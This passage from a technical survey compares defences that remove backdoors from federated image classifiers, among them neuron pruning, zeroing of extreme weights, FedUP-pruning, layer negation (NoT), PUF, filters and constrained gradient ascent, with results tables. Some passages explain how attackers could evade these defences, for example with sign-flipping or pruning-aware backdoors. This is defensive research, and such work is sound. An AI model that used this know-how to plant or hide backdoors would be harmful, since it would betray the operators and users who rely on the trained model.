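Pruning either worked or left the backdoor almost intact. Wherever it failed, the ASR stayed above 97%, although the server had removed at least 30 of the 50 neurons. The outcome could depend on a few neurons. When the attacker wanted the model to read a "1" as a "9", ranking and voting each removed 38 neurons, but the ASR was 99.9% after ranking and 0.3% after voting.

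Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to neurons that support both the backdoor and ordinary predictions. Suppose a neuron responds to a white square in the corner and also to the loop of a "9". It is active on clean images, so honest clients rank it highly, and removing it would make the model worse at recognising nines. FedUP-pruning is told which clients are attackers, so it can compare their weights with honest ones instead of looking for neurons that are inactive on clean images.

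The effect of pruning also depends on the trigger pattern. For one target, pruning reduced the ASR to 2.3% when the trigger had nine pixels but left it at 97% or higher when the trigger had one, three, five or seven.

### Fine-tuning and zeroing extreme weights

Because pruning alone was unreliable, Wu and colleagues added two steps. First, the clients fine-tune the pruned model for about ten ordinary rounds to recover lost accuracy. The attackers are still among them and can strengthen the backdoor again. The server therefore finishes with a step that needs nothing from the clients. It sets a weight w in the last convolutional layer to zero unless

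μ − Δ·σ ≤ w ≤ μ + Δ·σ

Here μ is the mean of the layer's weights, σ is their standard deviation, and Δ is a number the server chooses. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a Δ of 3 removes every weight above 0.3 or below −0.3. The server starts with a large Δ and lowers it until validation accuracy reaches a set limit.

The reasoning is that a backdoor supported by few neurons needs large weights. If ten neurons each add 1 point to the score for "9", two backdoor neurons must add more than 5 points each to make another digit win. Twenty backdoor neurons could do it with a little over half a point each, and none of their weights would look extreme.

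The experiments fit this explanation. Zeroing extreme weights without any pruning reduced the average ASR to 3.2% in a small MNIST network with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, but left it at 42.5% in a network with 20 and 50. Pruning helps even when it misses the backdoor, because it removes spare neurons that the backdoor could otherwise use in large numbers.

### Results of the full procedure

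Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both in percent and averaged over the attacker's targets (18 on MNIST and 9 on each of the other datasets).

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, split trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 98.3 / 99.7 | 88.1 / 99.7 | 72.4 / 87.6 |
| After pruning alone | Not reported for these runs | 82.8 / 23.6 | 71.9 / 46.6 |
| After pruning and zeroing | 94.4 / 8.4 | 82.5 / 1.9 | 71.1 / 13.0 |
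| After pruning, fine-tuning and zeroing | 96.9 / 4.7 | 86.4 / 6.4 | 71.5 / 32.7 |

On MNIST, fine-tuning improved both measures, probably because the recovered accuracy let the server zero more weights before reaching its limit. Some results were weaker than the average, even with all three steps. For example, the ASR was still 26% when the attacker wanted a "3" read as a "9".

On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning restored about four points of accuracy but also raised the attack success rate somewhat.

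In the CIFAR-10 test, four of the ten clients were attackers, and each trained the model on one part of a split trigger. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 0.4 points but increased the ASR from 13.0% to 32.7%. For the attack that made the model classify trucks as deer, the ASR was 4% with pruning and zeroing alone, but 49% when fine-tuning was added. The paper's abstract reports that the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 70 points, but that figure is for the version without fine-tuning.

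Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger before trying to remove the backdoor, also does not need to know who the attacker is. On MNIST it left an ASR of 3.8%, slightly lower than the full procedure did, but reduced accuracy to 93%. On Fashion-MNIST it left an ASR of 94.7%.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of attackers on MNIST from one to all ten clients. With more attackers, false rankings protected the backdoor neurons from pruning. The full procedure still removed most backdoors even when more than half the clients were malicious, because zeroing does not depend on what clients report. This is an advantage over methods that need an honest majority, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest it may not carry over to harder tasks.

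They also report that false rankings and pruning-aware training hardly affected the defence when attackers made up 10% of clients. They think a pruning-aware attacker would need to know which neurons the server will prune, which is nearly impossible. This seems too optimistic, because every client receives the global model and can measure which neurons are dormant on its own clean images. A client with images of only three digits would get a rough estimate, but an attacker with more varied data could do better.

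### Knowing when to stop

The server can measure clean accuracy after each neuron it removes, but it cannot measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. It therefore stops when accuracy falls, whether or not the backdoor is gone.

In two of the MNIST attacks, the server could not tell from accuracy whether pruning had removed the backdoor. After ranking the neurons, it removed 35 from a model that classified a triggered "9" as a "0", which left accuracy at 96.2% and the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%. It removed 36 from a model that classified a triggered "9" as a "2", which left accuracy at 96.5% and the ASR at 0.1%.

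Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty with centrally trained networks. The backdoors they tested stopped working only after the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, and the defender could not tell when that point had been reached. The defender has the same problem when choosing Δ. With Δ fixed at 3, zeroing left an attack success rate of about 35% for a three-pixel trigger and 0.4% for a single-pixel trigger.

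Pruning more neurons can damage the model and does not always weaken the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested Fine-Pruning on centrally trained object detectors. For three of them, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 50% only at pruning thresholds above 50% to 70%, where the detectors had largely stopped working. For one class of attack, the ASR rose as pruning increased.

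Two tests on federated models illustrate the two ends of this trade-off. In *FLAIN*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2024) pruned dormant neurons while allowing only a small loss of accuracy. The server had a small clean dataset, so it did not have to rely on clients' reports, and four of the ten clients were malicious. With non-IID data and a split trigger, pruning reduced the ASR to 0.2% or less on MNIST but left it between 79% and 92% on CIFAR-10.

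Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with Fine-Pruning in *SCRUB-FL*. They simulated 100 clients with non-IID data, made 20% to 40% of the clients malicious, and averaged the results over three kinds of attack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | ASR before and after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.7 to 72.7 | 98.4 to 8.7 |
| GTSRB | 96.2 to 42.4 | 99.1 to 9.8 |

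The backdoors mostly stopped working, but the traffic-sign model classified only 42% of signs correctly. Wehbi and colleagues attribute the errors to shared neurons, which they call "neuron entanglement", and propose retraining the model on generated inputs that resemble the trigger instead. Since they were promoting that alternative, they may not have found the best settings for Fine-Pruning, and 42% is surprisingly low for a method that includes fine-tuning to restore accuracy.

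### Reversing weights instead of removing them

Ding and colleagues' method, FLAIN, changes the weights of dormant neurons instead of pruning them. It needs both the initial and final weights of one layer. If a neuron starts with weights w₀ and training changes them by Δw, its trained weights are w₀ + Δw. FLAIN replaces these with w₀ − Δw, reversing the direction of the change, whereas pruning would set them to zero. FLAIN does this for neurons whose activation is below a threshold, and raises the threshold step by step until accuracy falls by a set amount of at most 3.5 percentage points.

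On non-IID CIFAR-10 with the split trigger, FLAIN reduced the ASR to about 2% on average and lowered accuracy by less than five points. Pruning had barely worked on the same task. A likely reason is that pruning only removes a neuron's support for the backdoor, whereas a reversed neuron lowers the score for the attacker's label when the trigger activates it. This can offset support from shared neurons that the server had to keep. Ding and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the reversal. Such an attacker might avoid it by keeping the backdoor out of dormant neurons.

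### Newer backdoors

Newer attacks are harder to remove by pruning. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested Wu and colleagues' ranking method with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and non-IID data. One of their attacks, F3BA, flips the signs of about 1% of the weights, choosing those that matter least to the normal task, and optimises the trigger to match. F3BA and two older attacks all got past the defence on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, only F3BA succeeded, because honest updates gradually overpowered the other two.

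This was a harder test than the original because the server pruned during training, while the attackers could still repair the backdoor. Zeroing extreme weights also caused sudden drops in accuracy in some rounds, because some of the large weights were important to the normal task.

Pruning works poorly against clean-label backdoors. The attacker alters training inputs but leaves their labels correct, so the network learns the trigger with the same neurons it uses for ordinary examples of the class. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied such attacks on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. Pruning until accuracy fell by four percentage points did not consistently reduce ASR. The experiment was not federated, but the explanation does not depend on who trained the network.

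In other recent tests on centrally trained models, pruning also left much of the backdoor behind. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), Fine-Pruning preserved accuracy but left an ASR of about 32%. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) guided pruning with an estimate of how the trigger changes each neuron's activity, which should be more precise than looking for dormant neurons. Pruning still left an ASR of 70% for one attack on CIFAR-10 and 56% for another on GTSRB.

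In those experiments, fine-tuning after pruning often raised the ASR, in one case back to 100%. Liu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning removed what remained of the backdoor after pruning, so their results do not hold for every backdoor. The risk is presumably greater in a federated model, because undetected attackers can take part in the fine-tuning.

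## One-shot pruning when the attacker is known

Romandini and colleagues designed FedUP-pruning for cases where the server knows which clients are attackers. It removes the weights that differ most between attackers and honest clients in the last round, so the server does not need to look for dormant neurons.

### What "one-shot" means

In FedUP-pruning, the server computes and applies the edit once. The edit damages the model, so the remaining clients train it for a few recovery rounds (one to three in the backdoor tests). Pruned weights can grow back during these rounds. "One-shot" refers only to the edit, and the recovery rounds may also contribute to the removal.

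Other authors use the term differently. Nan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in an unrelated paper also called *FedUP*, use it for a method in which clients send information to the server once and the server then trains a small filter on its own. In the master's thesis *Pruning Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoning Attack Recovery* (2026), Alqahtani prunes the model once before training to make it smaller, and removes malicious clients later with separate unlearning methods.

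### The edit, step by step

FedUP-pruning starts from the weights that every client sent in the last round and a list of the malicious clients.

1. The server averages the malicious clients' models, and separately averages the honest clients' models.
2. For each weight, it squares the difference between the two averages.
3. It multiplies the result by that weight's value in the global model from which the round started.
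4. In each convolutional and fully connected layer, it selects the few per cent of weights with the highest scores.
5. It takes the average of the honest models and sets the selected weights to zero.
6. It sends this model to the remaining clients for recovery rounds.

The score of weight j is therefore

sⱼ = (mⱼ − bⱼ)² · wⱼ

where mⱼ is the malicious average, bⱼ is the honest average and wⱼ is the value in the global model.

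The reasoning is that once a model has nearly converged, most weights hardly change in a round because they already suit everyone's data. Large differences remain where the attackers' training and honest training pull a weight in opposite directions. Multiplying by wⱼ favours weights large enough to affect the output.

FedUP-pruning removes some of the parts of a network that matter most, unlike ordinary pruning, which removes those that matter least. This lets it reach a backdoor that shares neurons with the normal task, which neuron pruning often missed. However, it also removes some of what the model learned from honest clients.

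In an invented layer of five weights, suppose the server prunes one.

| Weight | Global model | Honest average | Malicious average | Squared difference | Score, signed weight | Score, magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| C | −0.90 | −0.88 | −1.08 | 0.0400 | −0.0360 | 0.0360 |
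| D | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.0900 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| E | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.29 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The groups differ most on D, but D scores low because it is close to zero in the global model. Keeping D does little harm because the edited model starts from the honest average, which excludes the attackers' latest update to D.

The paper is unclear about whether to prune B or C. The printed algorithm multiplies by the signed weight, which gives B the highest score and C the lowest. But the text describes pruning the weights with the highest magnitude, which would mean ignoring the sign and pruning C.

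In a typical layer, often about half of the weights are negative. Under the signed rule, a server pruning 10% of such a layer would almost never select a negative weight. An attacker who knew this could try to build the backdoor from negative weights, for example by lowering the scores of every class except the target. Using the magnitude avoids this, but it is unclear which version produced the published results.

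### How many weights to prune

Romandini and colleagues recommend pruning more when clients' data are similar. With IID data, honest updates resemble one another, so malicious ones stand out, and the remaining clients can quickly relearn anything the server removes by mistake. With non-IID data, a pruned weight may encode something the model can learn from only one client's data. Non-IID training also overwrites old contributions faster, so less pruning is needed.

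They turn this into a formula for the share of weights to prune, P:

P = 0.14 z⁵ + 0.01, where z = (similarity − 0.5) / 0.5

Similarity is the average cosine similarity between clients' last layers, which is 1 when their weights point in the same direction. The fifth power keeps P low until the clients are very similar, and P cannot exceed 15%.

The measured similarities were 0.99 for IID data and 0.89 for non-IID data, which give z values of 0.98 and 0.78. With these values, the formula gives pruning rates of 13.7% and 5.0%. The paper states about 10% and 5%, so its IID figure does not match its formula. A server that applied the formula to the IID data would prune over a third more weights than intended.

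The backdoor experiments used 10 to 12% on IID data and 3 to 5% on non-IID data, which Romandini and colleagues describe as the best values for each setting. As with neuron pruning, an operator who does not know the trigger cannot find these values by testing. Romandini and colleagues say that small deviations do little harm and require at most a few extra recovery rounds, but they give no figures.

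They also propose an upper bound on the number of recovery rounds:

recovery rounds ≤ ⌈R* · P⌉

R* is the number of rounds retraining would take, and the brackets mean rounding up. If retraining takes 26 rounds and the server prunes 10% of the weights, the bound is 3 rounds. The bound is a rule of thumb, because nothing in the paper shows that pruning a tenth of the weights destroys at most a tenth of the training. It failed in one test with 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, and non-IID data, where the bound was ⌈75 × 0.03⌉ = 3 rounds and recovery took 4, although Romandini and colleagues say it held in every case.

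### Results against retraining

The backdoor tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5, 10 or 20 clients. Each attacker put a 3×3 white square in the bottom-right corner of 10% of its images. The table shows the settings with the most attackers. "Malicious data" means the attackers' poisoned images, so accuracy on them is close to an ASR, except that it is measured on training images.

| Clients (malicious) | Data | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | Accuracy on malicious data before and after (%) | The same after retraining (%) | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
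| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (2) | IID | 75 to 75 | 88 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| 10 (4) | IID | 75 to 73 | 89 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| 20 (9) | IID | 75 to 74 | 93 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 37 |
| 5 (2) | Non-IID | 75 to 73 | 93 to 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| 10 (4) | Non-IID | 74 to 73 | 90 to 3 | 3 | 1 | 23 |
| 20 (9) | Non-IID | 73 to 71 | 90 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 47 |

In all ten settings, including four with 30% malicious clients, accuracy on malicious data ended within one percentage point of the retrained model's. Clean accuracy fell by at most two points. For ten clients with four attackers and IID data, the paper gives clean accuracy after removal as 73% in one table and 75% in another, a difference too small to change the conclusion.

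Results were similar for label-flipping, an attack in which malicious clients mislabel some of their images without adding a trigger. In one Fashion-MNIST test, accuracy on malicious data fell from 54% to 20%. The retrained model scored 21%, so little of the attack's effect remained.

These are strong results for such a small edit, but the backdoor tests covered only one network, one dataset and one fixed trigger. All of them also had at least two attackers, making up at least 30% of clients. Romandini and colleagues chose this minimum because they considered 30% necessary for a poisoning attack to succeed. That is too high for backdoors, since one attacker among ten clients was enough in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A lone attacker may also be harder to remove. Averaging several malicious models partly cancels the quirks of each client's data and leaves what the models have in common,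 which is the backdoor. With only one malicious model, those quirks remain, and the server may prune weights that merely reflect unusual data.

### Whether the edit or the recovery does the work

The results table gives accuracy on malicious data only after recovery, so it doesn't show how much of the removal came from pruning. Romandini and colleagues tested this separately by replacing the pruning step with simpler alternatives and running ten recovery rounds in each case.

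Excluding the attackers without pruning anything weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Pruning the same share of weights at random helped slightly more, but some of the backdoor remained. Pruning the weights with the highest malicious magnitude removed the backdoor, but the model then took 8 to 10 rounds to regain its accuracy, and sometimes never did, because the weights were chosen without checking whether honest clients also needed them.

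The choice of which weights to prune therefore matters. Comparing against honest models seems mainly to protect clean accuracy, since a rule based on malicious weights alone also removed the backdoor.

All of these tests assume that only honest clients take part in the recovery. Suppose the detector finds three of four attackers among ten clients, so the server counts the fourth among seven "honest" clients. If each attacker shifts a weight by d, the difference between the two groups' averages shrinks from d to 6d/7. The same factor applies to every weight the attackers shift in this way, so the server still selects mostly the same weights.

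The missed attacker does more damage afterwards, because it keeps training the model on triggered images while the pruned weights can grow back. In the centralised experiments described earlier, fine-tuning after pruning could restore a backdoor even without an attacker. Romandini and colleagues did not test FedUP-pruning with an undetected attacker.

### When the server removes an honest client

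They did test the opposite mistake, in which the server flags and removes an honest client. The attackers seem to have stayed in training, since the tests with ten clients went from six honest clients and four attackers to five honest clients and four attackers.

| Clients (malicious) before and after | Data | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | Accuracy on the removed client's data before and after (%) | Recovery rounds |
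| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (4) to 9 (4) | IID | 76 to 76 | 99 to 86 | 2 |
| 20 (9) to 19 (9) | IID | 75 to 74 | 98 to 83 | 3 |
| 10 (4) to 9 (4) | Non-IID | 75 to 74 | 91 to 80 | 2 |
| 20 (9) to 19 (9) | Non-IID | 75 to 73 | 87 to 82 | 5 |

The mistake did little harm to the model's accuracy. An honest client's weights are close to the honest average, so few of them differ from it by much, and the weights the server prunes are probably not crucial. But the test does not show what happens when the server removes an honest client along with real attackers, which is how a detector with false alarms would usually fail.

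After removal, accuracy on the lost client's data was still 6 to 10 points higher than on test data. Romandini and colleagues consider this desirable because the data were valid. If a hospital had withdrawn its data, the same gap would mean the removal had failed, at least on IID data, where a retrained model should be about equally accurate on the hospital's images and on test images.

The server can erase more of an honest client's contribution by pruning more weights. In a separate test with ten honest clients, a small network and IID data, Romandini and colleagues pruned 30% of the weights to remove one client's contribution. After three recovery rounds, accuracy on that client's data had fallen from 74% to 56%, matching the accuracy on test data. Removing the contribution took about three times as much pruning as removing a backdoor, although the networks were different.

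Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, argue that unlearning should remove only what the model memorised from the removed client alone. It should not aim to make the model fail on that client's data, since a model retrained without the client still handles many of those examples correctly because other clients have similar ones. Their method, FedMemPrune, resets redundant parameters, which they identify as the main carriers of memorised information. FedUP-pruning removes influential weights instead. Both choices may be reasonable, since a backdoor has to change the model's output reliably, while memorising an example affects only the output for that example.

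### The honest-majority theorem

Romandini and colleagues state as a theorem that FedUP-pruning effectively removes the influence of malicious clients as long as they make up less than half of all clients. To prove this, they argue that an honest majority makes it possible to detect the attackers, and that near convergence, honest updates are small and consistent while the attackers' updates conflict with them. They conclude that pruning the weights where the updates conflict most removes the attackers' influence.

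This explanation of the method is plausible, but it is not a mathematical proof. It does not define "influence" or limit how much can remain. Under this explanation, the pruned weights are the ones most likely to be malicious, but it doesn't follow that pruning 5% or 10% of the weights is enough to disable a backdoor. With some detectors, the first step also fails in practice even when most clients are honest, as it did with FLDetector under the ALIE attack.

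Pruning does not need an honest majority, although most detectors do. Given a correct list of attackers, the server can calculate the same squared differences and start from the honest average whichever group is larger. A server that can reliably identify attackers without an honest majority might therefore be able to use FedUP-pruning against a malicious majority, though the global model would then contain less honest training to recover from.

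### Attackers who have stopped attacking

In the experiments, the server always removed the attackers in a round when they were attacking. A real attacker may have stopped long before anyone notices the backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that a backdoor can outlast the attack by hundreds of rounds.

If the attacker trains honestly in the last round, its weights differ from the other clients' only because its ordinary data differ. The server would then prune weights that have no particular connection to the trigger, which would probably work about as well as random pruning, and that was not enough to remove the backdoor. If the attacker has left, or the server did not select it for that round, the server has no malicious weights to compare.

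In *Never Too Late*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues studied attackers who alternate between attacking and behaving normally, and found that the backdoored models were indistinguishable from normal ones in both their low-level and high-level representations. Although this finding concerns detection, pruning methods that look for differences between malicious and honest models are likely to have the same difficulty.

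Even an attacker who never stops attacking may leave only a faint trace in a single round. Once the model gives the attacker's label to nearly every triggered image, the attacker's training has little left to correct, so its updates shrink. Honest clients have no triggered images, so their training may not reverse the attacker's changes to the weights. The idea of a lasting conflict fits label-flipping better, because honest clients have correctly labelled examples of the same kinds of image. In the backdoor tests, accuracy on malicious data was between 73% and 93% before removal, so further training could still have strengthened the backdoor. A backdoor with 100% accuracy on malicious data could be harder to locate.

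A server could reduce this problem by keeping all clients' weights from several rounds. A tracing method such as FLForensics already requires stored updates from regular checkpoints, and the server could use one from a round when the attacker was active. However, it would have to apply the resulting selection to a later model, where the backdoor may have moved to other weights. Romandini and colleagues did not test this.

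### Negating a layer

*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) uses a different one-time edit that multiplies all the weights in one layer, usually the first, by −1. The remaining clients then fine-tune the model. This method does not compare clients, and the server does not need to store anything from training.

The edit works by disrupting the dependencies between layers. Suppose a first-layer ReLU neuron computes 2 for an image with a bright corner and passes it to the next layer. After negation, the neuron computes −2 and the next layer receives zero, while images that used to produce a negative value now activate the neuron. Later layers receive inputs they did not learn to handle, and the loss rises sharply. Fine-tuning then has to make large changes to those layers, and it does so without the removed client's data.

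Khalil and colleagues support this with a lower bound on the time needed to forget. Let δ be the gap between the loss on the data to keep and the loss on the data to forget, and let ℓ be the loss on the data to keep. If fine-tuning follows the gradient without random noise for a time t, then

t ≥ (δₜ − δ₀)² / (L² · |ℓ₀ − ℓₜ|)

where L is the fastest rate at which the gap can change as the weights move. The gradient is small in a fully trained model, and its loss can hardly fall any further, so the denominator is small and forgetting must be slow. Negation raises the starting loss ℓ₀, which makes faster forgetting possible. But a lower bound cannot show that forgetting will actually be fast.

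Negation also destroys no information. In a network with tanh units and no constant terms, flipping the signs of the first layer's weights flips the signs of all its outputs, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Flipping the next layer's weights as well would restore the original network's behavior exactly, including its backdoor. Khalil and colleagues see the preserved structure as an advantage because it speeds up recovery. They prove that negation preserves this structure for several kinds of unit, including tanh, but only conjecture that this is approximately true for ReLU.

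In tests on a vision transformer, a type of image network, negating the early layer that processes image patches worked best. Replacing that layer with random weights or adding noise to it was hardly better than fine-tuning alone. Negating several layers strengthens forgetting but slows recovery. Negating a convolution together with the normalisation layer that follows it has no effect, because the two changes cancel out.

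Khalil and colleagues tested NoT against a backdoor with ten clients and Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. One client added a small pattern to 80% of its images and labelled them "airplane". Accuracy on that client's data was 15.6% after NoT, 15.7% after retraining and 23.2% after fine-tuning without negation. These figures include the fifth of the client's images that had no trigger, so they are not ASRs. NoT saved little communication in this test, using about 81% as much as retraining.

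### Does negation remove the right client?

Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues point out in *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) that NoT produces the same edited model whichever client leaves, and only the fine-tuning depends on which client left. In their CIFAR-100 test with IID data, accuracy on the removed client's data fell from 79.8% to 70.5%, while a retrained model scored 58.0%, so much of the client's contribution seems to have remained.

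Results for removing a whole class vary even more. Khalil and colleagues reported 0.7% accuracy on the removed class in Caltech-101. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that after NoT, the model still recognised 54% of the removed class with non-IID data and 34% with IID data, compared with zero after retraining.

NoT can also reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 47.9% to 44.4% in a backdoor test in *f-FUM* (2026). Romandini and colleagues found that NoT removed their backdoor but needed 5 to 20 recovery rounds, and that accuracy did not always fully recover. They attribute this to NoT disrupting an entire layer, including everything it had learned from the honest clients.

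Mora and colleagues propose PUF, a more selective edit. The client that is leaving trains the current model once more, and the server applies its update Δ in reverse, multiplied by a chosen factor:

wᵘ = w − 2Δ

The factor of 2 is PUF's usual setting when only the leaving client takes part in that round. The remaining clients then continue training as normal. In the same CIFAR-100 test, accuracy on the removed client's data fell to 62.8%, which was closer to the retrained model's 58.0% than NoT's 70.5% was. PUF needs no stored updates, whereas subtraction needs the client's total contribution.

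PUF suits a client that leaves in good faith. An attacker could send an update that weakens the backdoor, and reversing that update would then strengthen the backdoor. Mora and colleagues tested accuracy and membership inference on honest clients' data but did not test backdoors.

### Detecting and removing in one cycle

FedUP-pruning and PUF rely on another method to identify the attacker. *One-Shot Backdoor Removal for Federated Learning* (Pan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines identification and removal. It uses anomaly detection to find backdoor influences and a special way of aggregating updates to neutralise them in a single update cycle. It does not need extensive access to data or communication between clients.

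They report that the framework reduced backdoor threats and preserved the model's performance across several network designs and data distributions. Combining detection and removal could save time, but it makes removal depend on the anomaly detector. Detectors have often failed against unscaled updates and on non-IID data, so an operator should test the framework under those conditions first.

### A filter that leaves the weights alone

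In FedUP-filter, the method of Nan and colleagues, the server freezes the model's existing weights and inserts a small network, the filter, between the feature extractor and the classifier. The feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers called features, and the classifier turns the features into a label.

To train the filter, each client runs the data it wants to keep through the feature extractor. It groups similar features, averages each group, adds random noise to protect privacy, and sends the noisy averages to the server once. The server then trains the filter on them with this loss:

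L = 0.5 · (classification error) + 0.5 · (reconstruction error)

The first term encourages correct labels for the kept data, and the second encourages the filter to reproduce its input. The filter starts with random weights and never learns to reproduce the features of the removed data, so it should distort those features. The server needs both terms to keep the right information and block the rest. When Nan and colleagues reduced the weight of the first term to 0.1, the filter copied its inputs too closely, and the model still recognised 67% of a removed MNIST class, compared with none when the two terms had equal weights.

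This is a natural way to block a whole class, whose features differ from the rest, but why it should block a backdoor is less clear. If the trigger makes the feature extractor produce the features of a "9" for an image of a "1", the filter, which has learned to pass nines, should let them through, and the image should still get the attacker's label. The method has a better chance if triggered images produce features unlike those of any ordinary class.

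The backdoor test does not settle this. Nan and colleagues added triggers that made the model predict class 0, then measured accuracy on class 0 and precision, the share of class 0 predictions that were correct. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70% and precision 53% after filtering, compared with 73% and 60% after retraining. Both a working trigger and ordinary errors would lower precision by adding false class 0 predictions. Neither figure gives the share of triggered images that the model still labels as class 0.

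The evidence on removing a client's contribution is mixed too. On CIFAR-100, membership inference had a success rate of 69% on the removed client's data after filtering and 26% after retraining. The gap was smaller on the other datasets, and in one case the success rate was lower after filtering than after retraining.

Deleting the filter restores the original model, which Nan and colleagues present as an advantage. For a backdoor, this is a weakness, because any client that receives the model to run or train it could delete the filter and restore the backdoor. A hospital that wants its data erased has a similar objection, and the legal view that filters do not count as unlearning seems to apply equally to a filter inside the model.

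The filter's main strength is speed. The server trained one for CIFAR-10 in about six seconds, while retraining took over 15 minutes. An operator who controls every copy of the model could use the filter temporarily while a slower method repaired the weights, provided tests with the actual trigger showed that the filter blocked the backdoor.

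## Removing the backdoor by corrective training

Further training on clean data does little to remove a backdoor, so corrective training adds a signal that counteracts what the model learned from the removed client. The most direct signal comes from that client's own data. If the client cannot or should not help, the server has to work from the client's stored updates or from generated images that imitate suspicious images.

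### Raising the loss on the removed client's data

Training lowers the loss on a client's data, so one way to undo it is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise that loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training label. But as p approaches zero, both the loss and its slope grow without bound, and a client that continues the ascent ends up with something close to a random model.

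Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, therefore limit how far the client can move the model. The removed client i looks for the weights w that solve

maximise Fᵢ(w) subject to ‖w − w_ref‖ ≤ δ

Here Fᵢ is the average loss on the client's data, including its triggered images, and w_ref is a reference model, the average of the other clients' latest models. The client can calculate this average without seeing those models. It knows its own latest model wᵢ and the global model w̄, which is the average of all N clients' models, so

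w_ref = (N w̄ − wᵢ) / (N − 1)

The client starts at w_ref and takes ascent steps. Whenever a step takes the model farther than the limit δ from w_ref, the client moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Suppose w_ref is (1, 2), δ is 1, and a step leads to (1.9, 3.2). That point is 1.5 away from w_ref, so the client shortens the displacement from (0.9, 1.2) to (0.6, 0.8) and continues from (1.6, 2.8).

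w_ref still contains the backdoor, because the other clients started their last round from the backdoored global model and one round of clean training changes little. The limit therefore has to let the model move far enough from w_ref to lose the backdoor. But if the limit is too loose, the model also loses what it learned from the other clients. Halimi and colleagues set the limit, δ, to a third of the average distance between w_ref and ten random models. After five passes over its data, the client sends its model to the server, which uses it as the new global model, and the remaining clients run a few recovery rounds.

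In the backdoor tests, one client added a 3×3 pattern to most of its images. On MNIST, after one recovery round, the model had a clean accuracy of 95.3% and an attack success rate of 11.4% with five clients, and 96.6% and 12.4% with ten. Retraining needed more than five rounds to do as well. On CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the attack success rate was also close to that of a retrained model.

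### When recovery brings the backdoor back

In *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from this method when they ran it for longer. They allowed up to 100 rounds of removal and up to 200 rounds in total, including recovery. The table gives ASRs in percent and includes their own method, FedOSD.

| Dataset and classes per client | Before removal | Constrained ascent, before recovery | Constrained ascent, after recovery | FedOSD, after recovery | Retrained |
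| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, two | 99.1 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, five | 95.7 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 89.3 | 10.1 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, two | 89.7 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, five | 75.4 | 0.0 | 60.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 24.3 | 1.9 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The zeros before recovery are weak evidence that the backdoor was removed, since clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST had fallen to between 11% and 23%. Recovery then restored the accuracy and most of the backdoor on non-IID data. Pan and colleagues found that the distance between the model and the original shrank during recovery. Their explanation is that ascent leaves the model fairly close to the original, so the remaining clients' training pulls it back to the same region, where the backdoor still works.

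This was not an exact repeat of the original experiment, and Pan and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They also point out that δ must be tuned by experiment, which is hard for an operator who doesn't know the trigger.

### Conflict between forgetting and keeping

Accuracy falls during ascent partly because of gradient conflict, where a step that helps the model forget one client's data makes it worse on the other clients' data. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the removed client's data, and g_r the gradient of the loss on the data to keep. If the dot product g_f · g_r is positive, a step along g_f raises both losses.

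In an invented model with two weights, let g_f = (3, 1) and g_r = (1, 1). Their dot product is 4. A step of 0.1 × g_f raises the removed client's loss by about 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and the other clients' loss by about 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Projection subtracts the part of g_f that lies along g_r:

d = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r = (3, 1) − (4/2)(1, 1) = (1, −1)

The new direction has a dot product of zero with g_r and 2 with g_f, so a step of 0.1 × d raises the removed client's loss by about 0.2 and leaves the other clients' loss unchanged. Forgetting is slower, but small steps no longer harm the model's performance on the kept data. Larger steps can still cause some harm because of the curvature of the loss.

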